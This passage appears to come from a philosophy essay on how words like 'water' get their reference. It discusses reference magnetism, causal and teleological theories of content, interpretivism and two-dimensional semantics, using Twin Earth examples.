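The causal account rules out the rock because causal relations exist whether or not anyone has a word for them. But it doesn't solve the qua problem of whether "water" refers to H2O or to watery stuff.

### Naturalness

For the extra constraint, Lewis preferred a proposal by the philosopher G. H. Merrill to causation. He thought that causes matter to reference only when speakers' own descriptions mention them, as in "the stuff that usually makes me say 'water'", and a shuffle can reinterpret those descriptions. Merrill's proposal concerns the referents themselves. Most classes of things are arbitrary, and only a few have members that are objectively alike. Lewis called the less arbitrary classes more eligible to be referents. Philosophers now call this idea reference magnetism, and they call the degree to which a property marks a real similarity its naturalness.

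Lewis ranks the class of silver things as more eligible for reference than the class of metal things, and both as more eligible than the class of green things. The class of grue things ranks lower still. "Grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Even this class is far less arbitrary than most. Speakers can still refer to things with low eligibility. Lewis describes an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, and points out that he has just referred to it.

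On this account, the correct interpretation best balances the truth of what speakers accept against the naturalness of their words' referents. Lewis treats the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge, as perfectly natural. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. Williams suggests a toy version that counts the connectives, such as "and" and "not", in the shortest definition of the property each word refers to, then adds up the counts for all the words in the language.

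Here is an example with made-up numbers. Bob's community accepts 100 sentences about water. Two are mistakes, one about a glass of gin and one about a shimmer on a desert road. If "water" refers to H2O, 98 of the sentences are true, and suppose the definition needs 20 connectives. A rival candidate consists of H2O, the gin in that glass on that evening, and the hot air above that stretch of road. It makes all 100 sentences true, but suppose it takes 2,000 connectives to specify the glass, the evening and the road in terms of fundamental physics. Count one point against a candidate for each false sentence and one for every 100 connectives:

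| Candidate | False sentences | Connectives | Points against |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | 2 | 20 | 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 |
| H2O, the gin and the hot air | 0 | 2,000 | 0 + 20 = 20 |

H2O is by far the better candidate, so the two sentences really are mistakes. But this result depends on how false sentences are weighed against connectives. If one false sentence counted as much as 990 connectives, the two candidates would tie, and if it counted for more, the gin would count as water. Lewis says only that the weighting is vague, and he accepts that this leaves reference somewhat indeterminate.

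Naturalness also rules out most of the strange candidates. The definition of quus needs an extra clause, so "plus" refers to addition. Shuffling everything in the real world would usually make "water" refer to unrelated objects. A shuffle that only exchanged cats and dogs would still give "cat" a natural referent, but "barks" would then have to be true of an odd selection of cats. This is why Lewis scores whole interpretations, not single words. His method may not help with "gavagai", though, because he admits in a footnote that stages and attached parts of rabbits seem little, if any, less eligible than rabbits.

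The correct interpretation of a word is the one that best balances naturalness against fit with the speaker's use. Naturalness comes in degrees, so a word can refer to something that isn't fundamental. Neither H2O nor watery stuff is on the list of fundamental properties, and if Bob's word "water" had to refer to something on the list, such as charge, almost everything he says about water would be false. Lewis points out that people had words for sticks, cats and stars long before they had words for the properties of quarks.

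With degrees, the method picks H2O as what Bob means by "water". H2O and watery stuff fit his sentences equally well on Earth, but H2O has the shorter definition. Defining it requires describing protons, neutrons and electrons and how they combine, and the ions and isotopes in real water add to the length. Defining watery stuff requires saying what "drinkable" means, and so describing a good deal of the human body. The result could change if Bob moved somewhere with rivers of XYZ, where taking "water" to mean watery stuff would make many more of his sentences true.

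Williams applies the same idea to Newton's "mass", which Field thought was indeterminate between rest mass and relativistic mass. Physicists today find rest mass more interesting, and we readily describe Newton as having talked about it. If rest mass is also the more natural of the two, that could make it the referent. Lewis himself cited Newton's word as an example of indeterminacy, so he evidently didn't expect naturalness to settle every case.

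### Can naturalness overrule Bob?

Suppose that Bob knows all the chemistry, has thought carefully about XYZ, and still says that it is water. Chalmers, in *Twentieth Excursus*, asks whether naturalness could make someone like him wrong. He distinguishes several forms of reference magnetism:

- On the weak form, naturalness matters only because speakers' own understanding of a word requires a natural referent. By "gold", they mean something like "the natural kind that these samples belong to".
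- On the strong form, which he attributes to Lewis, naturalness also helps to fix reference independently of anything speakers believe or are disposed to judge.
- On the ultra-strong form, it can even overrule what speakers would judge after learning the facts and reflecting on them.

Chalmers shows how odd the ultra-strong form is with an example he tentatively credits to John Hawthorne. Europe's outline is much more complicated than a rectangle. If simplicity could overrule everyone's informed judgment, "Europe" might refer to a rectangular region, and most of what people believe about its borders would be false.

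Chalmers also doubts the strong form of the claim about naturalness. People say that "gold" refers only to the element, and not to fool's gold as well, because they learned the facts and judged for themselves that fool's gold isn't gold. Naturalness seems to matter more for "mass" than for "weight", and least for "Canberra", as we would expect if its role depended on what speakers want from each word. Lewis gave much the same reason for thinking that causation matters only through speakers' descriptions, so he should have treated naturalness the same way.

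Weak magnetism can't answer Putnam by itself, since shuffling the referents of words could change what "natural" refers to, too. Chalmers accepts that something other than speakers' beliefs must help fix reference. He suggests conscious experience and the role words play in inference. He adds that naturalness might help where speakers are irrational or have no dispositions at all. Quus would be a case of missing dispositions, because Bob has none about numbers too large to write down.

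For "water", Chalmers's view is more plausible than the ultra-strong one. If Bob would stop calling XYZ "water" once he knew the facts, his judgment and naturalness agree. If he would still call it "water", the fact that H2O has a shorter definition is a poor reason to tell him that he doesn't know what counts as water. If he has no settled view, only naturalness could decide whether his word covers XYZ.

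### Why should physics matter?

Even if naturalness gives the right results, its relevance to language is puzzling. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, asks why the fundamental properties of physics should affect what the ancient Romans were talking about, when they had no idea what those properties were. One answer is that we should believe a theory of reference if it gives the right results and does so better than its rivals. Williams doubts that this will satisfy anyone who wants an explanation.

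Williams finds a better explanation in Lewis's earlier work. In 1975 Lewis held that the right account of what words mean is just the best theory that fits the meanings of whole sentences, but he worried that "best" depended on how we happen to judge theories. He later had a similar problem with laws of nature, which he took to be the generalisations that follow from the theory of the world that best combines simplicity with informativeness. Anyone can make a theory look simple by inventing a word that means "is such that the whole theory is true" and using it to state the theory in one short sentence. Lewis's solution was to compare theories only after translating them into a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. If we judge theories of reference the same way, the eligible interpretation is the simple one. This would also explain why linguists are right to prefer simple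 theories of what words mean.

Lewis's account doesn't explain why simplicity in his preferred language, whose basic words stand for the natural properties, should count. Williams imagines two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy measures how simple definitions are in Lewis's language, and Cate measures how simple they are in a language whose basic words stand for shuffled versions of the natural properties. Cate's method will favour shuffled referents.

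Shamik Dasgupta turned this kind of worry into a general challenge in 2018. Sider (2022) sets it out in *Dasgupta's Detonation* using invented words. Grue and similar properties are "shmatural", and the relation that words bear to them is "shmeference". If it is part of the nature of reference that words refer to natural properties, it is equally part of the nature of shmeference that words shmefer to shmatural ones. The challenge is to explain why anyone should care about reference rather than shmeference. Dasgupta's main target is the claim that we ought to describe the world in natural terms. He is willing to explain this by human habits and interests, but people who believe in objective naturalness can't do that without giving up the objectivity.

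Sider replies with an account of what makes a question objective. He says that whether an appletini is a martini isn't objective, because people could have used "martini" more strictly without changing the job the word does, and neither meaning is more natural. Now suppose there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars. People could have used "lithium" for all lithium except that atom, and "there is lithium on Mars" would then have been false. But that meaning is so much less natural that it doesn't make the question any less objective. Sider argues that shmatural alternatives to "ought" are harmless for the same reason.

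Sider's reply appeals to naturalness to defend naturalness, so Dasgupta is unlikely to accept it. Sider concedes this and says he only wants to show that someone who believes in naturalness can remain unconvinced by Dasgupta's challenge. He also assumes, without giving a full theory, that the correct account of what scientists ought to aim for mentions natural properties.

His test is still useful for Bob. If watery stuff is about as natural as H2O and could do the same job for English speakers, the question of whether XYZ is water is like the one about appletinis. If H2O is much more natural, the question is like the one about lithium. H2O is much more natural by Lewis's measure, but anyone who shares Williams's puzzlement about the Romans will want a reason to use that measure.

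### Did Lewis hold this view?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that the theory in *Putnam's Paradox* is a bad one and that Lewis never really accepted it. Schwarz (2019), in *Lewis on magnetism*, defends both claims, which he had first made in 2014. He has three main complaints about the theory:

- It gives no role to the conventions by which people use language to communicate, although Lewis had based his own account of meaning on them.
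- It can make the meanings of words obscure to the people who use them competently, which makes it harder to explain why they talk as they do.
- It works only if something else has already fixed the meanings of logical words such as "not" and "everything".

The complaint about obscurity is weaker for "water" than in general, since externalists already accept that people in 1750 referred to H2O without knowing it. The complaint about logical words is serious, because the shuffle above kept the meaning of "everything" fixed, and Lewis noticed that Putnam had no right to assume this. Sud argues, with formal proofs, that natural referents for predicates don't prevent radical indeterminacy in words like "everything", and that on a slightly stronger assumption the predicates become indeterminate again too. To fix this, he proposes that the meanings of logical words can also be more or less natural.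 That makes the theory more demanding, because it would then require objective facts about which meaning of "everything" is the natural one.

As evidence that Lewis didn't hold the theory, Schwarz cites his warnings in *Putnam's Paradox* that it would be better to start with people's attitudes and then turn to their language, but that he will discuss the problem on Putnam's terms. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree, citing letters in which Lewis says that reference needs such a constraint. Schwarz thinks the letters also fit his reading, but admits that a footnote elsewhere is harder to explain. In it, Lewis says that the more eligible candidate is the referent by default when speakers do nothing to favour another.

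On Schwarz's reading, naturalness first helps to determine what people believe and want. Their beliefs and wants, together with their conventions, then determine what their sentences mean. "The sky is blue" is about blue and not some grue-like colour because speakers believe the sky is blue. An AI that followed this approach would start by working out which beliefs and desires make the best sense of what Bob does beside the river, rather than by comparing definitions of "water".

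## Can information, function or rational interpretation fix the referent?

If Bob's sentences get their meaning from his beliefs and desires, we still need to explain why those beliefs and desires are about water. Philosophers have proposed explanations based on what causes a thought, what the thought is for, and which interpretation makes the best sense of the thinker. Most of their theories start with brain states and deal with words later. Suppose a group of neurons fires whenever Bob thinks of water, and this firing, which we can call his "water signal", leads him to say the word. What does the signal represent?

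### Vodka

The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age because trees normally add one ring a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes several attempts to explain thought in a similar way. The American philosopher Fred Dretske developed one of the most influential. According to the encyclopedia's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), he held that a signal indicates water only if water is present and the probability of water is one, given the signal and certain background conditions.

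People can have false thoughts, even though nothing can indicate falsely in this sense. Bob's signal sometimes fires at a glass of vodka. If the signal represents whatever causes it, it represents water or vodka, and Bob hasn't made a mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because adding another "or" to what the signal represents turns any error into a truth. The signal has other unwanted causes too. It fires when someone asks Bob what comes out of taps, and a surgeon could set it off with an electrode.

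Counting only the causes that operate in good conditions, when Bob has time to sniff the glass, doesn't settle what his signal represents. Even in perfect conditions, light from the water reaches his retina before the signal fires, so the signal might represent the pattern of light. Dretske proposed in 1981 that a signal gets its content during a learning period, with a teacher's help. Fodor replied that nobody can say when that period ends. And if young Bob had seen a glass of vodka the day before it ended, his signal would have fired then too, so perhaps he learned "water or vodka". His parents meant to teach him about water, but the theory also has to explain what makes their intentions about water.

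Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, is called asymmetric dependence. Applied to Bob, his signal represents water if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that water causes the signal.
2. Anything else that actually causes the signal does so only because water does, and water's power to cause it doesn't depend on the other thing in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, whichever link came first.

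Vodka sets off the signal because Bob takes it for water. If water stopped setting it off, vodka would stop too. But if Bob learned to sniff his glass, vodka would stop setting it off but water still would. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating isn't a thought about food.

The electrode is harder to exclude, as Adams and Aizawa pointed out in 1994, because it would fire the neurons whether or not water did. If water turned purple, it might no longer set off Bob's signal, but anything with water's old look still would, so the signal seems to depend more on the look than on the water. Fodor's critics also suspect that his theory is circular. It is supposed to explain what the signal means, but there is no obvious reason why vodka's power to fire some neurons should depend on water's unless the signal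 already means water and Bob confuses the two.

### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantics is the view that representations get their content from their functions, in the sense that a heart has the function of pumping blood. On the usual explanation, hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this history gives a heart its function even when it has stopped. Bob's signal can then be wrong when he sees vodka, much as a heart can fail to pump blood.

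The difficulty is to say exactly what the function is. Dretske noticed this in 1986 when he considered bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them down towards magnetic north, and so into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Somebody who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets have then misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north.

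Most of the debate is about a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies. Ruth Millikan thinks the frog's visual signal means "frog food", because the system that uses the signal helped earlier frogs survive when the signal coincided with food. Karen Neander objects that a frog's eyes can't detect nutrition, so evolution can't have favoured frogs for responding to it. She thinks the signal means "small, dark, moving thing". Nicholas Agar includes both the appearance and the nutrition in the signal's meaning. Manolo Martínez prefers the natural kind that explains why these features occur together, so the signal means something like "fly".

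These proposals disagree about when the frog makes a mistake:

| What the signal means | Frog snaps at a small dark pellet rolling past | Frog snaps at a small dark edible beetle | Frog snaps at a large pale edible moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| frog food (Millikan) | mistake | correct | correct |
| small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | correct | correct | mistake |
| small, dark, moving frog food (Agar) | mistake | correct | mistake |
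| fly (Martínez) | mistake | mistake | mistake |

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to argue against Millikan. A mutation gives them a brain state that responds to red, and because they enjoy this, they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only for that reason, so on Millikan's theory the state means that there are no snorf nearby. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk straight towards a red flag in a crowd of them. Millikan accepts the result and replies that creatures can represent properties that don't cause their representations, as when a tortoise thinks "food this way" even though it can't see that something is nutritious.

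Bob had to learn about water, so his case differs from the frog's. Millikan holds that evolution gave people mechanisms for learning to recognise substances, and that such a mechanism, as it works, acquires the purpose of recognising a particular substance. Bob's beliefs about the substance don't determine the extension of his concept. Since he learned from H2O, his concept is presumably of H2O.

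David Papineau starts with desires instead. In his view, a desire is for whatever effect led evolution or learning to favour it. A belief is true if it guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. Bob goes to the tap because he wants to drink, wash and make tea. XYZ would satisfy all these desires, so Papineau's theory seems to favour watery stuff as the referent of "water".

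Kawczyński (2026), in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*, argues that evolution can settle such questions better than naturalness can. He grants, for the sake of argument, that biologists can't always say which of two functions a trait has. But he thinks that one interpretation of a language will help its speakers survive more than the others, and that small differences in fitness will break any tie over the generations. This can't help with Bob's word, because nobody on Earth has ever lived longer by tracking H2O rather than watery stuff, or the reverse.

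### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide by accident and form an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman, whom his friends and family can't tell from the original. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a historical account of functions, his organs have no functions and his brain states represent nothing. On this account, a swamp copy of Bob could ask for water, drink it and say thank you without ever thinking about water.

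Many people find this absurd. It seems especially odd if Swampman is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is already a thought about something. Neander and Millikan answer that the intuition is false. They compare his thoughts to water without H2O, which people can imagine even though it's impossible if Kripke and Putnam are right. Thoughts may likewise turn out to require a history. The comparison won't persuade anyone who thinks XYZ is water.

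Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no swampmen, so it doesn't matter whether one could have thoughts. Peter Schulte objects that a theory can't reduce thoughts to facts about selection if it admits that thoughts could exist without selection. Bence Nanay removes history from the account of functions. On his view, a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's heart has a function from the start. But critics have attacked this account too.

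In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski drops the emphasis on biology and holds that a thing means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect. A map and the land each carry information about the other, but on this account the map is about the land, and not the reverse, because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the land.

Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". In the historical sense, something must actually have optimised the object. In the structural sense, the object only needs to be arranged as we would expect if something had. If we use the structural sense, Swampman has thoughts at once, but gas molecules that drift for a moment into the shape "1+1=2" also have a meaning. If we use the historical sense, the gas has no meaning and Swampman, at first, has no thoughts.

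Demski thinks one can choose either sense. He also points out that Swampman needn't lack thoughts for long, even in the historical sense. As Swampman looks around, his brain will begin correcting his beliefs to fit what he sees, which is itself optimisation, whereas the gas drifts apart. Theories on which only evolution creates functions can't use this answer, but theories like Millikan's and Dretske's, on which learning can also create them, presumably can. Demski warns that his discussion is too loose to support firm conclusions.

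### Truth or knowledge?

*Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on the philosophy blog Brains, describes a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University. They told the post's author that the attempt to explain content by information and function had failed, and that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The author thought the attempt had made important progress.

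Davidson instead held that the correct interpretation of speakers is the one that makes them mostly right, where that is plausible. He called this the principle of charity. Bob sometimes calls vodka "water", but he also says that children can drink water and that it doesn't burn. If his word covered vodka too, that would make a few of his remarks true but many more false. So charity implies that he is wrong about the vodka. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if charity were built into interpretation, traditional worries about whether there is an external world, or other minds, could not arise.

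Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that interpretation should maximise knowledge instead of truth. *Fixing Reference by Maximising Knowledge* discusses his main example, in which Emanuel sees a stranger, Celia, at a distance. He judges from her face that she has a certain character and past, and he is wrong about all of it. By coincidence, every detail fits Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of. Suppose there are ten such details, and that he also judges "she is standing in front of me".

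| "She" refers to | True judgments | Judgments that are knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Celia | 1 | 1 |
| Elsie | 10 | 0 |

If we choose the referent that makes the most of Emanuel's judgments true, his "she" refers to Elsie, which is plainly wrong. If we instead choose the one that gives him the most knowledge, "she" refers to Celia, because his ten judgments would be true of Elsie only by luck and so wouldn't be knowledge.

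*Fixing Reference by Maximising Knowledge* argues that Williamson's principle fails in other cases. A speaker meets a butcher called Jones at the market. The next day he sees another man, Smith, raking leaves, and takes him for Jones. Of eight sentences the speaker accepts, four express knowledge if "Jones" refers to Jones, and six do if it refers to Smith. So if the principle is applied by counting sentences, "Jones" refers to Smith. The margin grows if the speaker watches Smith closely and learns more about him, but watching someone for one afternoon shouldn't change whom a name refers to.

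One can count known facts instead of sentences, so that two sentences expressing the same fact count once. In the simple case, the correct interpretation then wins by four known facts to two. But the speaker may also have sentences that express his knowledge of Jones without using the name, such as "that guy was at the market". The interpretation on which "Jones" refers to Smith then loses no knowledge, and in one version of the example the two interpretations tie at seven known facts each.

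### Making Bob reasonable

In his 1974 account of how to interpret a person, Karl, Lewis wanted to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his life history. This kind of charity doesn't consist in counting truths or knowledge, since someone who has seen only misleading evidence ought to have some false beliefs.

Robert Williams develops this idea and combines it with teleosemantics. He gives a summary of his 2020 book in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021). The account has three layers:

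- **Perceptions and intentions** get their content from functions. The metal strip in a thermostat represents a room temperature because its function is to bend in response to that temperature, and Williams thinks that human perception works in roughly the same way.
- **Beliefs and desires** get their content from whichever interpretation makes the person most rational, given what they perceive and do.
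- **Words** get their content from beliefs and desires, through the conventions of a language.

Williams doesn't extend the simple account of functions to beliefs, because a belief can be false when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but it falls down. Her belief was reasonable but false, so its content can't be whatever state of the world produced it.

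This approach gives some reason to favour H2O. When Bob finds that one kettle of water boils at a certain temperature, he expects the next kettle to do the same. That is sensible if his concept is of a substance whose samples share a nature, and less so if it covers anything clear and drinkable. Williams claims more generally that his theory explains why words tend to refer to natural properties.

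In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers (2021) calls Williams's book the "new leading edge" of the attempt to explain representation in naturalistic terms. One drawback is that Williams treats facts about which beliefs and actions are justified as basic, whereas Dretske, Millikan and Fodor hoped to explain representation using only causes and functions.

### Bob moves to Twin Earth

Suppose Bob moves to Twin Earth in his sleep and never learns that its rivers contain XYZ. The theories give different accounts of what his "water" refers to:

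| Theory | On Earth | In his first week on Twin Earth | After forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's learning period | H2O or watery stuff | H2O or watery stuff | the same, or watery stuff if he is still learning |
| Asymmetric dependence | H2O, if the look of water can't be the referent | nothing | nothing |
| Function, on Millikan's account | H2O | H2O | H2O, or XYZ if recent history counts |
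| Maximising truth or knowledge | H2O or watery stuff | watery stuff | watery stuff |
| Williams's rational interpretation | probably H2O | probably H2O | probably XYZ |

Dretske's theory can't separate H2O from watery stuff on Earth, because Bob's signal indicated both while he was learning. If he goes on learning on Twin Earth, the signal still reliably indicates watery stuff, but it no longer reliably indicates H2O. It doesn't reliably indicate XYZ either, if we count his childhood.

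Asymmetric dependence gives the strangest result, because a single drink of XYZ would leave Bob's word without a referent, even when he is talking about the baths he had as a child. While Bob lives on Earth, XYZ never actually causes his signal, so the second condition doesn't apply to it. The condition applies once he drinks his first glass. Since he can't tell the liquids apart, anything that stopped one from causing the signal would stop the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories notes that the dependence is then symmetrical, so the signal can represent neither liquid. By the same reasoning, it can't represent both together. Fodor could say that XYZ causes the signal only because Bob mistakes it for H2O, but this assumes that the signal already means H2O.

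On the functional account, Bob is wrong about the river when he arrives, because his signal got its purpose on Earth. Whether he stays wrong depends on how much of the past counts. A penguin's flippers descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight, so some philosophers say recent selection determines a trait's function. If the same is true of learning, forty years of XYZ should be enough to give Bob's signal a new purpose.

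Demski's version suggests this could happen sooner. If Swampman's thoughts can become about his surroundings soon after he looks around, it is unclear why Bob's should take decades, although Bob does arrive with beliefs that fit another liquid. Demski also allows a speaker to mean something different from what the word means in the community. If the speaker says "wire" for a hose, he means hose, but the word doesn't, because other people keep correcting such uses. Similarly, Bob might mean H2O in his first week while the word he shares with his new neighbours already refers to XYZ.

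Bob never makes the mistake that Putnam attributes to him if we choose the referent that maximises the truth or knowledge in what he says. If "water" refers to H2O, everything he says about water in the new river is false, but if it refers to watery stuff, most of it is true and he knows it. Excluding watery stuff as a referent doesn't help much, because Bob's word would then switch from H2O to XYZ when his sentences about the new liquid outnumbered those about the old one. If he moved at thirty and talked about water at a steady rate, that would happen at about sixty, or earlier if he talked about it more after the move.

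Williams's theory deals with the newcomer better. Bob has every reason to think that the river contains the liquid he grew up with, so interpreting him as meaning H2O makes him reasonable but wrong. After forty years, most of his evidence and nearly all of his plans concern XYZ. He also shares a language with people who use "water" for XYZ, which on Williams's account affects how we should interpret his concepts. But if Bob has never cared what water is made of, and would keep using the word in the same way after learning the chemistry, then interpreting him as meaning watery stuff might make the best sense of him on both planets.

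An AI that used Williams's theory would have to study how Bob reasons about water as well as what he calls "water". If it used Millikan's, it would also need to know where he had lived.

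## What does Bob's own understanding contribute, and can he know what he means?

Bob's surroundings and history help fix what his "water" refers to. David Chalmers and the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson accept that the referent isn't in Bob's head, but they think his own understanding contributes a rule for finding it. If Bob learned enough about the liquids around him, he could use the rule to work out which of them is water. On this view, Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth had the same rule in 1750, and it led to H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other.

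The view is a form of two-dimensional semantics, which gives each word two kinds of meaning.

### Two ways to think about XYZ

For this purpose, Twin Earth is another way Bob's own surroundings might be, with XYZ in all the rivers, and not a distant planet. Bob can think about this possibility in two ways:

- "If the rivers have contained XYZ all along, then water is XYZ."
- "If the rivers had contained XYZ, they wouldn't have contained water."

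Both sound right to anyone who agrees with Putnam. In the first, Bob supposes that the chemists have made a mistake and that Twin Earth is how things actually are. In the second, he accepts that the rivers contain H2O and imagines that things had gone otherwise. The truth of "water is H2O" therefore depends both on which world is actual and on which world the sentence describes. Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, gives a grid for the word "water", from which these truth values for "water is H2O" follow:

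| | Describing Earth | Describing Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| **If Earth is actual** | true | true |
| **If Twin Earth is actual** | false | false |

The top row gives the sentence's secondary intension, which is its truth value in each possible world, given how things actually are. The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives its primary intension, which is its truth value in each world if we suppose that world is the actual one. On Chalmers's account, a sentence is necessary if its secondary intension is true in every world, and people can know it by reflection alone if its primary intension is true in every world. "Water is H2O" meets the first condition but not the second, so it is necessary even though chemists had to discover it. For "Water is the main watery stuff around here", roughly the reverse holds, since Bob can know it without doing chemistry, but it could have been false.

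If Bob used "water" for watery stuff, whatever its composition, the top right cell would be false and the bottom left one true, but the diagonal would stay the same. So an AI that only asked Bob what he would conclude if his own rivers turned out to contain XYZ would get the same answer whichever way he used the word. To tell the two uses apart, it would also have to ask what he would say about rivers of XYZ given that his own contain H2O.

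The rule must account for where Bob is. If the universe contains both planets, Bob could know its complete physical description and still not know whether water is H2O or XYZ, because he might live on either planet. Chalmers therefore adds a person and a time to each possible world, as a "you are here" marker.

### A rule without a definition

Chalmers says that the primary intension of "water" picks out, very roughly, the dominant clear, drinkable liquid that the person at the marker is acquainted with. This resembles descriptivism, except that he doesn't think any description captures the rule exactly. *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson 2001) uses an example about knowledge to explain how someone could have a rule without a definition. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona,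 though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers can tell that Smith's belief was true and justified but wasn't knowledge, even though philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge and failed.

Likewise, Bob only needs to be able to reach the right conclusion about water when he has enough information, stated without the word "water" or its synonyms. In their 1999 criticism of the proposal, Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker pointed out that a definition such as "the unique watery stuff around here" goes wrong if the lakes contain two such liquids. Chalmers and Jackson agree. They say we would conclude that there are two sorts of water if the two liquids were about equally common, but might count only one as water if the other were confined to small pockets. They take our ability to make these judgments as evidence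 for the rule.

Block and Stalnaker also asked which words on Twin Earth count as "water". If any word with that spelling counts, "water" might refer to sand there. If only words that refer to H2O count, it can never refer to XYZ. Requiring something in between, such as that the word follow the same rule, assumes what Chalmers set out to explain. He replies that the rule concerns what Bob, using his actual word, should conclude if he supposes that his own rivers contain XYZ, not which words people use on Twin Earth. Bob can even suppose that nobody has ever said anything, which leaves no words to compare.

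Another objection is that Bob's conclusions rest on experience. Perhaps he cares about composition only because he has learned that liquids with the same composition usually behave alike. Chalmers and Jackson would add whatever information he relied on to the description of the world, so that he needs nothing else to reach his conclusion. Philosophers still dispute whether he could then know the conclusion by reflection alone. For interpreting Bob, it matters more whether his rule for deciding what "water" refers to stays the same as he learns.

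### Does Bob have one rule?

Chalmers and Jackson concede that nobody can discover the composition of water by reflection, but they think reflection can reveal how that composition matters to what "water" refers to. The philosopher Laura Schroeter doubts that speakers have such reliable access to how their words refer. In *The limits of conceptual analysis* (2004), she argues that people are just as fallible about how the composition matters as about what it is.

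She and John Bigelow have also questioned whether there is a stable rule to discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objections to Generalized 2D Semantics*, such critics think that people's judgments about cases have better explanations than fixed criteria in their heads. Bob may never have considered a river of XYZ until someone asks him about it. He then weighs what he knows about liquids against what he wants to use the word for, and might weigh them differently next year. Some critics add that a word refers to whatever its user *should* settle on after refining his criteria to suit the facts and his interests, and that his present criteria may not reveal what that is.

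Heavy water is a good test of this disagreement. When chemists counted it as water, they might have been applying a rule they already had, improving their understanding of the same subject, or changing what the word meant. Defenders of the two-dimensional account can allow some refinement, but they say a big enough departure from the original understanding changes the meaning.

Chalmers answers objections about poor judgment by idealising. A child can't identify water in every imaginable situation, but there may still be conclusions she ought to draw from enough information, and he needs only those. This is a reasonable way to discount slips and confusion, but it makes it less clear that the rule is in her head. A brain scan would show only how she does reason, and to say how she ought to, someone might already need to know what she means by "water". Raatikainen, in *Chalmers and Semantics*,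 finds Chalmers's reasoning circular in places and doubts that his theory can do everything he promises.

### Speakers who know very little

Someone who knows only that Feynman is "a physicist or something" seems to have no rule that would single him out, and Putnam seems to have none that would single out elms. The usual reply is that the rule can mention other speakers. Chalmers and Jackson give the example of the French astronomer Leverrier, who used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Suppose his wife knew only that Neptune was something her husband was looking for. Even if she learned everything about the planets, she couldn't tell which of them was Neptune until she also learned what he intended by the name.

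For "Gödel", Chalmers suggests a rule like "the person called 'Gödel' by those from whom I got the name". Kripke's objection to a similar idea was that speakers forget where they heard a name, but Bob can rely on whoever taught him the name without remembering who it was. The rule also isn't circular, as long as the chain ends with someone like Leverrier, who didn't get the name from someone else.

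This view is called causal descriptivism. In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers attributes it to Lewis and gives the description "the entity causally responsible for my use of 'Gödel'" as an example. Causal descriptivists agree with Kripke that the chain of speakers matters, but think it matters because speakers treat it as mattering. Their evidence is that people who hear the story about Schmidt judge for themselves that "Gödel" refers to the thief. Chalmers argues against the alternative, that the chain works independently of speakers' judgment. If the chain could fix a name's referent against everyone's informed judgment, people could be hopelessly wrong about whom they were discussing. If it never does that, there is little reason to think it works independently.

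But people's agreement with Kripke doesn't show that their own rules make the chain fix the referent. The chain might fix it anyway, and they might agree because they have noticed that it does. The surveys also raise a problem for causal descriptivists. A large minority of the American students in the 2004 study said the speaker was talking about Schmidt. If those answers reflect the students' own rules, then in Kripke's story some of them would be talking about Schmidt and their classmates about Gödel, even though they had all learned the name from the same lecture.

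Chalmers accepts that rules can differ between speakers. He and Jackson imagine a city-dweller who knows water only from taps and a beach-dweller who knows it only from the sea. Their rules differ, even if both rules pick out H2O. So the rule isn't part of what "water" means in English, and an AI couldn't assume that Bob's neighbour has the same rule as Bob.

Bob's rule for "arthritis" is probably something like "whatever the doctors here call 'arthritis'". Burge's patient would then have had the same rule in both of Burge's communities. An internalist can be right that this rule is the part of the patient's understanding that stays the same, and an externalist can also be right that it isn't enough to give him a belief about arthritis.

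### Knowing one's own thoughts

People don't normally need evidence to know what they are thinking. But if what Bob means depends on what is in the river, it seems he would have to test the river to find out what he means.

Burge replied in 1988 that some thoughts about one's own thinking can't be false. Suppose Bob thinks, "I am thinking that water is wet." That thought includes the thought that water is wet, so both are about the same liquid, which is H2O on Earth and would be XYZ on Twin Earth. Bob therefore can't be wrong about which liquid he is thinking about. He can know what he is thinking without first ruling out Twin Earth, just as he can know there is a glass in front of him without first ruling out every possible illusion.

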